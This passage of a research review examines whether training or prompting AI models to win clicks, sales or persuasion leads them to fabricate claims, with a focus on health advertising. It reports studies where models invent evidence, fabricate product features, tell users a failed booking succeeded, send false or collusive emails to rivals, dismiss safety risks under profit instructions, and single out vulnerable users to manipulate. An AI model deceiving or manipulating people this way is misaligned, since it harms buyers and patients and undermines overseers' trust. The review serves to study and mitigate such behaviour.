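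Yang and colleagues then let customer complaints lower a seller's rating, which also reduced its sales. The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. Fabrication dropped sharply when the software also added a note after each fall in rating, asking the model to reconsider what might have caused it. With a version of the note that stayed in the prompt, fabrication settled at 20% for Llama and 16% for Google's Gemma, the two heaviest fabricators. The method works only if misled customers complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones. Pantron's customers rarely asked for their money back, so a rating based on complaints might never have fallen.

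*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely matches an advertiser's cycle of reading results and rewriting. The products were real software tools that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram, with ten competing on each platform. A seller model wrote each tool's description, and AI agents acting as buyers chose a tool from the descriptions alone. In each of 19 rounds, the seller saw how often buyers had picked every tool and could rewrite its own text. Its only stated goal was to be selected more often. The researchers had already run every tool on every task, so they knew which claims were true.

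All five seller models ended up claiming more than their tools delivered. On Amazon, the tool makers' original descriptions listed an average of 0.4 kinds of data that the tool usually failed to return. That rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 with four of the models. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash it rose to 5.6, and the sellers copied the most popular descriptions until theirs all looked alike. Tools that could do almost nothing went from winning no customers to winning a quarter to two-fifths of them, and buyers' success rate on Amazon fell from almost 90% to about 30%, roughly what they would have got by choosing at random.

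The buyers started afresh with each task, so they never learned from a bad purchase. That makes the tools a fair stand-in for health products whose effects people can't judge. But most of the models exaggerated only mildly in the same conditions, so weak feedback from buyers did not by itself produce severe exaggeration. In a shorter rerun on Amazon, adding one sentence that told Gemini to claim only what its tool returned reduced its exaggeration to a mild level. A similar instruction had little effect in Yang and colleagues' market, where the models were older and the prompts pushed them harder to win.

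### Rival vending businesses

Two other studies from 2026 examine commercial pressure that comes from a model's instructions rather than its training. A company might give similar instructions to a model that also writes its ads, though neither study tests ad copy.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the company Andon Labs. Typically, four models each manage a vending-machine business in the same place for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, buys stock, sets prices and can email its rivals. The models are instructed to run a profitable business, and the instructions neither encourage nor discourage honesty. The study covers 20 simulations, 13 models and 2,583 emails.

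Li and colleagues used another language model to classify the emails, and compared factual claims with the simulation's records. They found that 12.6% of emails were misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. About 65% of the misaligned emails, or roughly 8% of all emails, contained false claims. The total was 11.5% and 10.4% with classifiers built on two other companies' models. The real figure may be higher, because the main classifier identified only 57% of the misaligned emails in a test on 50 emails labelled by one researcher.

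Most of the false claims were about past payments or deliveries, such as money a business said it had sent. They look more careless than deliberate. Only about a fifth of the emails with checkable claims came straight after the model looked up any of the relevant facts. The main classifier found no stated intention to deceive in the reasoning behind any of the 131 false-claim emails it examined, although it was given only summaries of that reasoning. Under the FTC's test, it would not matter whether a false claim in an ad was careless or deliberate.

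Researchers must check that a model knows the truth before they can tell whether it is deceiving or merely confused. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) runs this check on customer-service agents whose employer's interests conflict with the customer's. According to Tang and colleagues, it found that some models deceived customers and others almost never did. Li and colleagues also found large differences, with rates from 3.5% to 38.1% across models. More capable models were neither more nor less honest.

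The vending study does not show that competition caused the false claims. Li and colleagues had no comparison group of models that emailed each other without competing. Models whose revenue was falling were not significantly more likely to send misaligned emails, although only 196 emails could be used to test this. Models were more likely to send them if they were low on stock or had recently received a misaligned email from the rival they were writing to. Misaligned emails also became less common as the year went on, which is the opposite of what one would expect if competition steadily made the models less honest.

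### An instruction to maximize profit

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) isolated the effect of a profit instruction more cleanly. Eight models reviewed safety documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each document contained a warning sign and a company expert's reassurance. In one, accidents had doubled from one quarter to the next but were still below the level that required a report to the board. Some prompts also told the model that its primary objective was to maximize the company's profitability. Across 3,600 trials, a panel of three models judged whether each response took the risk seriously or dismissed it.

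The profit instruction raised the share of risk-dismissing judgments by 6.8 percentage points and cut the share of responses that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models still mentioned the risk in more than 99% of their reasoning, but more often used profit as a reason to dismiss it.

The average shift was 6.8 points, but it varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B barely changed. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift shrank from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

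On four of the models, So also tried other objectives. Telling them to maximize efficiency or growth had about the same effect as telling them to maximize profit, and "sound business judgment" had nearly as large an effect. Telling them to put safety first made no difference. This rules out simple obedience, So argues, because a model that merely followed the direction of its instructions would have become more cautious. Combining profit with safety still produced a shift of 6.4 points, just short of statistical significance. This suggests that adding "and keep it safe" to a prompt for ads that sell may not be enough.

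One of So's documents comes close to a decision about a health claim. The company must decide whether a bathroom cleaner needs an eye-irritation warning. The cleaner's test result falls on the legal boundary, and a survey shows that a "Warning" label would make consumers 37% less likely to buy it. Telling the models to maximize profit had little effect here because, even without that instruction, they usually accepted the expert's view that no warning was needed.

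## Experiments that train models to persuade

El and Zou trained their models on a single round of buyers' choices, which limited the effect of selection. Other researchers have trained models for longer, or on far more data, to change people's beliefs or win their approval. None of these experiments used advertisements, but several compared the same model before and after training on a listener's reaction. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, suggested that developers could use click-through rates for this kind of training, much as marketers use A/B tests to find slogans.

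### Prosecutors and a simulated juror

In the most detailed experiment, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research and Princeton University simulated a courtroom (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*). (This is not the Wei who worked on Baidu's INTERACTOR.) They used 1,221 criminal trials heard at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, each with a case summary and a fixed list of evidence. One language model plays the prosecutor and has three rounds to convince another model, the juror, that the defendant is guilty. After each round, the juror model outputs a probability of guilt.

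The fixed list makes fabrications easier to count than in an ordinary ad. Wei and colleagues counted a fabrication whenever the prosecutor asserted a specific fact, such as a named witness, a document or a date, that was in neither the evidence nor the case summary.

The prosecutors were Qwen3-8B, which El and Zou also trained, and the smaller Qwen3-4B. Wei and colleagues trained them on 1,121 trials for 100 steps and kept the other 100 trials for testing. The reward was

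final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score,

where the format score only encouraged the right layout. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest, but honesty earned nothing. The penalty for drifting from the original model was also weak, with a weight of 0.01. In the formula for training with a drift penalty, a habit that raised the juror's belief by just 0.05 would multiply its odds by about 150 at the optimum, although 100 steps may stop well short of that.

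Neutral jurors initially assigned guilt a probability of 0.5, while stubborn jurors started at 0.1 and had instructions to require overwhelming evidence. With a stubborn juror, training increased the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The largest possible shift was 0.9. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six.

In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained 4B model told the juror about a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the case dates from before 1914, when London pubs had no video cameras. The trained 8B model, prosecuting a man for forgery, cited three numbered items of evidence that did not exist, including a confession made under oath.

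The 4B model used false information in nearly all games after training with a stubborn juror, compared with 73% after training with a neutral one. This complicates the idea that sceptical buyers keep sellers honest. In Rhodes and Wilson's model, buyers discount a claim because they know how often sellers lie. The stubborn juror discounted weak arguments and asked for stronger proof, but it had no reason to doubt that proof because it had been told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true.

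Real shoppers receive no such assurance, so the experiment probably exaggerates how well fabrication works. But shoppers who assume that any clinical trial mentioned in a supplement ad must exist are in much the same position as the juror, even if they distrust such ads in general.

### What the reward favoured

To find out which persuasion strategies worked, Wei and colleagues listed 42 and called 11 of them misaligned. Four of the 11 distort the facts, for example by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. The other seven coerce the juror, for example by threatening it or dictating what probability of guilt it should hold.

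Wei and colleagues then examined 8,800 games with the stubborn juror, played with several kinds of prompt. Because some trials are easier to win and some prompts produce better arguments, they removed the average effect of each trial, and of each combination of prompt and model, from both the juror's final belief and the record of which strategies the prosecutor used. They correlated what was left of the two. A strategy scores highly if games that contain it end with a higher belief than expected for that trial, prompt and model.

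Misrepresentation, dictating the juror's belief and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with success, and training increased these three the most. But logical appeals and anchoring (setting a reference point early in the argument) were also associated with success. Training rewarded larger shifts in belief however the prosecutor achieved them, so it could favour whichever effective strategies were easiest for the model to discover.

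These associations may not be causal. A longer argument could contain more inventions and also be more convincing for other reasons.

The list of strategies also leaves out much of what makes an ad misleading. Testimonials, appeals to popularity and time pressure count as acceptable. The prosecutor may choose which evidence to reveal, and the juror knows this. An ad that cites the one favourable trial out of five would therefore count as honest persuasion under these rules, though the FTC could treat it as deceptive.

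### Whether the models recognised their inventions

Wei and colleagues call a fabricated claim deception if the model can tell that it is unsupported, and hallucination if the model mistakes it for part of the record. To distinguish the two, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They then asked the version of the model from each point whether each claim was a true fact about the case.

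The researchers questioned the model in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw only the case summary, the evidence and the claim. In the other, they replayed the trial up to just before the invented claim, then had the judge interrupt and demand a truthful answer. In one case, an 1804 murder trial that followed rumours of a ghost in Hammersmith, the prosecutor had claimed that nobody reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing.

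Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, which suggests that they had become more blatant. Yet when Wei and colleagues tested every version on the same claims, the more heavily trained versions accepted more of them as true. The models also made more mistakes in the replayed trial than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that only some of the fabrications were deceptive.

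Every claim in the test was fabricated, so a model that had only become more inclined to answer "true" would appear worse at spotting fabrications. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model considered whether the claim was true while writing its argument. Jones and Bergen's definition of strategic deception avoids the problem because it depends on whether a system produces falsehoods selectively when rewards or instructions favour them.

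If training a model to persuade weakens its ability to recognise claims it has made up, a company should not rely on the model that writes its ads to check them, especially in the same conversation in which it wrote them.

### From the courtroom to nutrition advice

Wei and colleagues also tested the trained prosecutors on two tasks that were not part of the training. In one, the model plays a seller who wants a buyer to view a house. In the other, it plays a nutritionist who tries to persuade a patient to take steps to improve their energy levels. The nutritionist task is the closest any of these training experiments comes to health advertising.

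The nutritionist works from a list of up to five statements about what boosts energy, each marked true or false. Protein, regular exercise and drinking more water are marked true, while herbal teas and cutting out all carbohydrates are marked false. There are 28 games, one for each combination that contains at least one true statement.

Both models fabricated substantially more on this task after their courtroom training, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. The training had therefore changed how the models gave health advice, although it rewarded them for winning trials and not for health claims. A company could see a similar effect if it trained an ad-writing model on all kinds of products and then used it to advertise supplements.

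But the 28 games all draw on the same five statements, so they cover very little of nutrition. The count also measures something narrower than misleading health claims. It could include a real study that the nutritionist cited but that was missing from its list, yet it would leave out a false claim that herbal tea boosts energy, because herbal tea is on the list.

### Attempts to keep the arguments honest

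Wei and colleagues tried several ways of reducing misaligned strategies. The simplest was a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. They combined this prompt with clean demonstrations, 614 arguments free of misaligned strategies, which the model learned to imitate before its persuasion training. The demonstrations came either from the model itself or from GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable OpenAI model.

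They also tried subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the prosecutor used. The table shows the percentage changes they reported, all with the stubborn juror. The first three rows describe models before any persuasion training, and the last two describe models after 200 training steps with the penalty.

| Method | Misaligned strategies per game, 4B | Misaligned strategies per game, 8B | Belief shift, 4B and 8B |
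|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with rules | −6.2% | −13.8% | – |
| Rules and the model's own clean demonstrations | −19.2% | −27.2% | – |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's clean demonstrations | −45.1% | −16.4% | – |
| Rules and penalty | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% and +26.0% |
| Rules, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and penalty | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% and +48.5% |

Despite the prompt and the demonstrations, the models soon returned to misaligned strategies once training rewarded belief shift alone. Those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the rest. In one game, the 4B model listed the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and wrote that it would make no false claims. It then told the juror about a threatening letter, including its date, that it had invented.

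The penalty lasted because it was part of the reward, but it made the models less persuasive. Training on belief shift alone had increased the shift by about 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model, far more than the gains in the table. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations recovered some of the difference. With both the penalty and the demonstrations, the two small models reached about the same balance of persuasion and honesty as GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.5.

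Most of the improvement came from a reduction in coercive strategies; false or distorted facts were harder to remove. This may be partly because the prosecutor received a single penalty of 0.3 for using false information, however many times it did so. A first false claim increased the prosecutor's reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 0.3, but further false claims added no penalty. The all-or-nothing landing-page reward in Baidu's system has the same gap, which a penalty for each false claim would close.

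Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognise fabrications, using a mix of real evidence, accurate paraphrases, invented claims, and copies of real evidence with one detail changed. The models became almost perfect at telling true from false, yet used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty reduced those strategies but did not make the models significantly better at recognising fabrications. A model that can fact-check ad copy will therefore not necessarily write accurate copy if the reward still favours invention.

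The penalty also reduced misaligned strategies in the nutrition and house-selling tasks. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same general pattern as the smaller models.

### One model as both juror and judge

The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was used as the juror, to count the fabrications and to determine when the penalty applied. If it tends to miss some kind of distortion, that distortion could persuade the juror, escape the penalty and go uncounted in the results. Training against the penalty could even favour distortions of that kind.

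Replacing the juror with a DeepSeek model gave similar results, so the findings do not depend on one particular juror. Wei and colleagues report no such replacement for the judge. They had doctoral students review its verdicts on 30 games, and the students agreed with 95% of the verdicts. However, the students saw the verdicts before giving their own, which may have increased agreement. The 30 games came only from untrained models and models trained with the penalty. None came from the models that averaged more than six fabrications per game, so the students did not check the verdicts behind that average, the most striking number in the study.

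### Political conversations with real people

Real people might resist made-up claims that convince a simulated juror. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiment with human participants. Nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. A model with web search then judged the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84).

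One of the study's methods closely resembles choosing among ad drafts. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. With two of Meta's Llama models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The share of claims rated accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points.

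Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the same Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The first method had lowered the models' accuracy, but this one raised it by 4.9 points, without significantly changing their persuasiveness. Whether learning from successful persuasion makes a model less truthful therefore depends on how the model is trained.

Using the reward model to select replies added only about 0.6 points for commercial models such as GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

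Prompts affected accuracy more than selection did. The most persuasive prompt told the model to focus on facts and evidence. With this prompt, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share of accurate claims fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions they tested, persuasiveness rose by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones helped. The models probably made more mistakes because they were making so many claims. In the conditions designed for maximum persuasion,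 they made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9.

In the courtroom, by contrast, false information was strongly associated with success. A fabricated confession can decide a trial if the juror must believe it, but another invented statistic adds little to a political argument that already contains twenty.

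A search ad has room for one or two claims, so it cannot persuade by quantity of information. Its wording matters if a bigger promise attracts more buyers than a modest one, which a political conversation does not test. The results apply more directly to long sales pages and shopping chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested fixed 200-word messages. The accepted manuscript gives their effects as 6.1 and 6.9 points, around 3 points less than conversations with the same models. But the accuracy figures come from the conversations, and nobody in the study was deciding whether to buy anything.

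If false claims are mostly a by-product, a seller could remove them and lose little persuasive power. Predicted clicks fell only slightly when Baidu's system removed unsupported claims, which is consistent with this.

### Shop assistants and missing facts

Two studies from another Princeton team test settings closer to selling. (Their first author is a different Liang from the one behind Claim Advisor.) For *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an online shop where a customer wants a particular feature and chooses between three products, such as televisions. The customer can't see the features, so has to ask a chatbot that has the product information.

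They trained the chatbot as developers commonly train assistants, by rewarding the replies that users prefer. A larger Llama model simulated the users. It compared two conversations and picked the better one before the outcome of the purchase was revealed. During training, satisfaction rose while the actual value of the customers' decisions fell.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, then measured what the trained chatbot said about the cheapest product. They created three versions of each of 1,200 shopping situations, in which the product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B said the product had the feature.

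| What the chatbot's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The row with no information is the closest to an unsubstantiated health claim. There, the trained chatbot still claimed the feature more than four times out of five.

The increases are far larger than in El and Zou's experiment, partly because Liang and colleagues deliberately created a conflict in most of their situations. They did this by making the cheapest product either lack the feature or come with no information about it. El and Zou's models could usually write an attractive pitch from a product's real features.

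Liang and colleagues also asked the chatbot multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability it gave each answer as a measure of its belief. They defined a "bullshit index" as

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|.

The index is near 0 when the chatbot's claims follow its beliefs or reliably contradict them, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. Training increased the index by about 0.29, and the chatbot's beliefs remained more accurate than its claims. This suggests that training made the chatbot indifferent to the truth more than confused about it. Wei and colleagues found that their trained prosecutors also became worse at recognising fabrications, but the two teams measured belief differently, so the results may not conflict.

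Some misleading answers contained no false statement. A financial chatbot might mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk, a tactic called paltering. According to Liang and colleagues, paltering became more common after training, and its association with bad purchases nearly doubled in strength. It became the most harmful of the four tactics they studied, ahead of unverified claims. Paltering is hard to label consistently, and human raters agreed only slightly on such categories. The table instead uses a simpler check against the product's known features.

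### Ratings given after the purchase

The *RLHS* study also tested a remedy called hindsight simulation. The researchers told simulated customers how the purchase had turned out, for example whether the television really had 8K resolution, and then asked for a rating, rather than asking straight after the conversation. A false promise earns a worse rating this way because the customer learns that it was false.

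Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who shopped for invented products using replies the chatbots had generated in advance. The researchers valued each decision at 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
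|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who wanted to return the product | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first. A company that collected only those ratings would see no reason to prefer the honest one, even though customers of the other chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

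For ads, the natural equivalent is to train on refunds and repeat purchases instead of clicks, but these are weak evidence for credence goods such as sleep supplements, whose benefits buyers can't easily judge even after use. Because this method simulates outcomes, a developer could get around that problem by telling the simulated buyer of a magnesium capsule what the clinical trials found before asking for a rating. Somebody would have to review the trials first. Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurants and online courses, but not on health products.

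### Learning which users to mislead

Training on approval can also teach a model to treat people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure and couldn't see it for themselves, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

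In another task, simulated users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Some were written to be gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. The others gave good ratings for sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to identify them from the background information it received. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

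Personalization can favour misleading ads even when they get a lower average response than truthful ones. Suppose a false promise doubles the response of 2% of readers and cuts the response of the other 98% by a tenth, and that both groups respond equally to truthful ads. Across all readers, misleading ads then get about 0.92 times the response of truthful ones (*w* = 0.92). If everyone sees the same ads, ten rounds of selection would reduce the share of misleading ones from 5% to about 2.3%. If the system can tell the groups apart and select ads for each separately, *w* is 2 for the susceptible readers, and ten rounds would raise the share of misleading ads they see from 5% to 98%.

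Williams and colleagues created the vulnerable users and their ratings themselves, so the experiment does not show how many real people would respond this way. A conversation also gives a chatbot more information about someone than most ad-writing systems have about a reader. But the result held when the user descriptions did not mention gullibility, and training also made larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, behave harmfully.

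Two common safeguards were only partly effective. Adding standard safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But while the booking chatbot then stopped lying about successful bookings, it unexpectedly learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather, and the filter missed this manipulation.

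The manipulative models often scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as they had before training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ at all. A company that checked only the ads its system writes for typical readers could miss targeted health claims in the same way.

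## What investigators find in health ads online

The training experiments show how a model's claims can change when it learns from people's reactions, but not what real sellers publish. Journalists, non-profit groups and government lawyers have examined hundreds of thousands of published health ads, but they rarely see the drafts a seller discarded or the sales figures the seller used to choose between versions.

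### Miracle cures and invented doctors

The largest of these collections is in *Clickbait Cures* (2026), a report by the non-profit group Reset Tech on 350,549 Facebook ads for 390 supplements and similar products. Most of the ads ran between 2023 and 2026 and targeted people in the European Union. Regulators and consumer bodies had already flagged 76 of the products as illegal, unsafe or harmful.

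Many of the ads make much stronger claims than "supports restful sleep". One says that diabetes will disappear in two days. Others promise to restore hearing completely, or to get rid of varicose veins at home in three days. Diabetes comes up in 16,733 of the ads, and 1,221 cast doubt on metformin, a standard drug for type 2 diabetes. Some of these quote invented patients who say they stopped taking metformin after trying the supplement. A reader who did the same could suffer a dangerous rise in blood sugar.

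*A Pill Hard To Swallow* (Bouchaud, Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 46,000 ads of the same kind on Meta's platforms. The advertised products include supposed treatments for arthritis, parasites and prostate trouble.

*Social media platforms are failing to block dubious health ads*, by the UK consumer group Which?, describes 12 ads for prostate drops, glucose monitors, a breathing device, slimming patches and bee venom cream. Several claimed the backing of organizations such as the FDA or the UK's medicines regulator, which denied any connection. Some buyers complained that nothing arrived. A woman with diabetes paid £19.95 for a glucose monitor and received a device that measures blood oxygen. Sellers who never intend to deliver the advertised product can't expect repeat purchases, so they don't risk losing any by lying about it.

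Misleading ads can also promote drugs that work. In *Weight Loss Advertisements*, a December 2025 letter to Meta, 35 US attorneys general complain about ads for GLP-1 weight-loss drugs (Tong, Jackson and colleagues, 2025). Most of the advertisers sell compounded versions, which pharmacies mix themselves and the FDA has not reviewed for safety or effectiveness. Dozens of ads suggest that these versions are FDA-approved, or that they are identical to or better than the approved drugs. One ad guarantees "no side effects", and another shows an AI-generated person shedding 208 pounds while a voice exclaims "three weeks!" The drugs do cause weight loss, so the deception is mostly about safety, approval and speed.

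Invented experts appear in many of the newer ads. Silverman's *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was* (2026) reports on an investigation by the news site Indicator and six partners into products linked to Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company. The journalists analysed more than 30,000 Meta ads for diet apps, supplements and devices, and found more than 70 fake doctors and health experts. One ad cited an invented gynaecologist and led to an article in which three more invented doctors endorsed the same diet app. Other ads claimed, without medical evidence, that the Pulsetto device could help treat symptoms of depression. Kilo's managers say they did not know about widespread harmful practices and did not coordinate the marketing, according to BNS's *Teisėsauga pradėjo ikiteisminį tyrimą dėl „Kilo grupės“* (2026).

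In July 2026, *The Fake Influencers Selling Wellness on Your Feed* in The New York Times described hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and influencers who promote supplements to Americans, apparently aiming at older women. Some of the ads claim that supplements work better than prescription drugs, according to a summary in EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads*. One woman with an autoimmune condition bought Rosabella moringa capsules after seeing an endorsement on Facebook. She later learned that some of the pills were contaminated, and said her health had worsened while she was taking them.

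In February 2026 Humann, a competitor, sued Ambrosia, the company behind the Rosabella brand, over hundreds of TikTok videos, according to 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*. Many of the videos feature AI-generated doctors who, Humann alleges, exaggerate the benefits of beetroot products. Ambrosia responds that Humann has not shown that Ambrosia induced the videos' creators to make those claims.

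An ad can also mislead with almost no health claim. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products*, describes TikTok posts for an app that reminds people to take their weight-loss injections. In one, an AI-generated woman cries over a kind message from her sister, who has found out about the injections. In another, a daughter tells her mother that she has seemed less tired lately. The invented daughter's remark suggests a health benefit without any direct promise from the app.

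### How the investigators chose their ads

| Investigation | How the investigators found ads | Number | Who judged the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset Tech | Searched Meta's public ad library for known slogans, product names and advertisers | 350,549 ads | Its researchers; regulators and consumer bodies had flagged 76 products |
| Bouchaud and colleagues | Searched for medical terms in texts that at least five pages had published | More than 46,000 ads | The researchers, mainly by Meta's advertising rules |
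| Silverman | Traced ads linked to one network of companies | More than 30,000 ads | The journalists, who also interviewed experts |
| Which? | Picked examples from Facebook and Instagram | 12 ads | Its staff, a dermatologist and organizations named in the ads |
| Tong and colleagues | Picked examples from Meta's platforms | 16 linked examples | The attorneys general, citing Meta's rules and the FDA |
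| The New York Times | Examined ads on social media | Hundreds of AI-generated characters | Its reporters |
| 404 Media | Followed a lawsuit and the creators' own tutorials | Hundreds of videos | A competitor, in the lawsuit |
| Harrison Dupré | Looked at TikTok accounts promoting apps | A handful of posts | The reporter |

All of these investigators were looking for bad ads, so their totals cannot show what share of health ads is misleading. Reset Tech's sample of 390 products, for example, included only those advertised with extreme medical claims. The searches also favour blatant claims over subtle ones, because a two-day cure for diabetes is easy to reject, while judging "supports restful sleep" requires reading the trials.

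The totals are also a poor measure of growth. In an earlier note, also called *Clickbait Cures*, Reset Tech counted about 35,000 Facebook ads in October 2024. The newer figure is ten times as large, but it includes the earlier ads and covers more years and nearly five times as many products.

Some figures look like rates of problem ads but measure something else. The 45% in the headline of *45% of Medicines Banned in Spain Still Run Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es, is the share of banned medicines that still have ads, not the share of ads that promote banned medicines. The older research on magazine and television ads for weight-loss products did produce true rates, because the researchers also classified the ads without problems.

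There is also little evidence that language models wrote the text of the ads in these collections. The AI-generated material the investigators identified was mostly faces, voices and pictures.

### What the platforms earn

Meta charges for an ad whether or not its claims are true. In November 2025, Reuters reported from internal company documents that Meta was earning large sums from fraudulent ads, and Reset Tech calls such ads a persistent source of Meta's revenue. Meta does not publish what commercial advertisers spend, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its revenue comes from misleading health ads.

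Kilo's audited accounts show revenue of €404.3 million in 2025 and more than €200 million spent on marketing. A former marketing employee told Silverman that some products spent €1.5 million to €2.5 million a month on Facebook ads. At that rate, one product would bring Meta €18 million to €30 million a year. If a false claim sells well, the seller can afford to show the ad more often, and Meta earns more.

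Meta rejects the suggestion that it tolerates such ads. A spokesman said that the company had removed the ads and pages in Reset Tech's report that it found had breached its policies, according to The Star's *Facebook has a health scam problem* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The Consumer Federation of America and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands have sued Meta, alleging that it let scam ads spread. The spokesman said that their allegations "misrepresent the reality of our work". Meta also told Which? that its automatic detection had already removed the ads in question, though the profiles that posted them stayed up until Which? reported them.

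Bouchaud and colleagues describe a test from earlier work that suggests Meta checked ads less strictly than ordinary posts. The researchers found thousands of approved ads with pornographic images. When they uploaded the same images as ordinary posts, Meta removed them automatically, so the company could detect the images but had not blocked them in ads. Revenue is one possible reason, but the test cannot show Meta's motive.

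### Intent, cheap production and selection by results

Investigators could find many false claims in health ads even if optimization caused none of them. Some sellers intend to mislead from the start, and AI makes ads cheaper, so those sellers can publish more of them. Optimization has a separate effect when sellers keep or copy false claims because those claims brought in more clicks or sales. This can raise the share of ads that are misleading even if sellers publish no more ads than before.

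Much of the deception Reset Tech found was intentional, such as attributing invented words to a real cardiologist. The false claims are also older than the AI-generated material. The FDA warned about one of the weight-loss products in 2018, and the slogan "Why are the pharmacies silent?" has run since at least 2023, but the campaigns turned increasingly to AI-generated pictures and videos only in 2025. Sellers may still have selected the old slogans by testing them years ago and keeping the ones that worked. In February 2026, 97 German ads promised an end to diabetes in the same words that sellers had used as early as 2023. Sellers may have reused those words because they sold well, or because it was less work than writing new ones.

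There is also good evidence of cheap production. The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026) reports that the owner of an untested supplement called Modern Antidote markets it almost entirely through AI-generated characters, including an Amish woman with more than 300,000 Instagram followers. Maldita.es (2026) found 25 verified Instagram accounts that use AI-generated people to give health advice and sell supplements on Amazon. One of these characters, a supposed Siberian healer, offers a way to reverse high blood pressure permanently. The page for the supplement she promotes has a disclaimer that the product is not intended to treat any disease.

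Honest sellers can use the same tools, so cheaper ads would not necessarily raise the share of misleading ones, but they would if dishonest sellers save more. An honest supplement company still has to pay for trials and legal review, and AI does little to make trials cheaper, while a dishonest company mainly needs a convincing doctor in its ads, which AI can now supply for very little money.

The Rosabella case comes closest to selection by results. In a tutorial quoted by 404 Media, creator Harry Chang explains how he made a video about a "secret" for a clean liver. He copied the script from another account, changed it to present the supplement as a traditional remedy little known in America, and used AI tools to generate the speakers and their voices. The video drew 1.3 million views and, according to the tutorial's title, earned him $67,420. Creators received a commission on each sale,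 so those whose videos led to sales had the most reason to continue. The company behind the brand also advertised a job making ten AI videos a day, using "preset scripts and styles" and "proven formulas".

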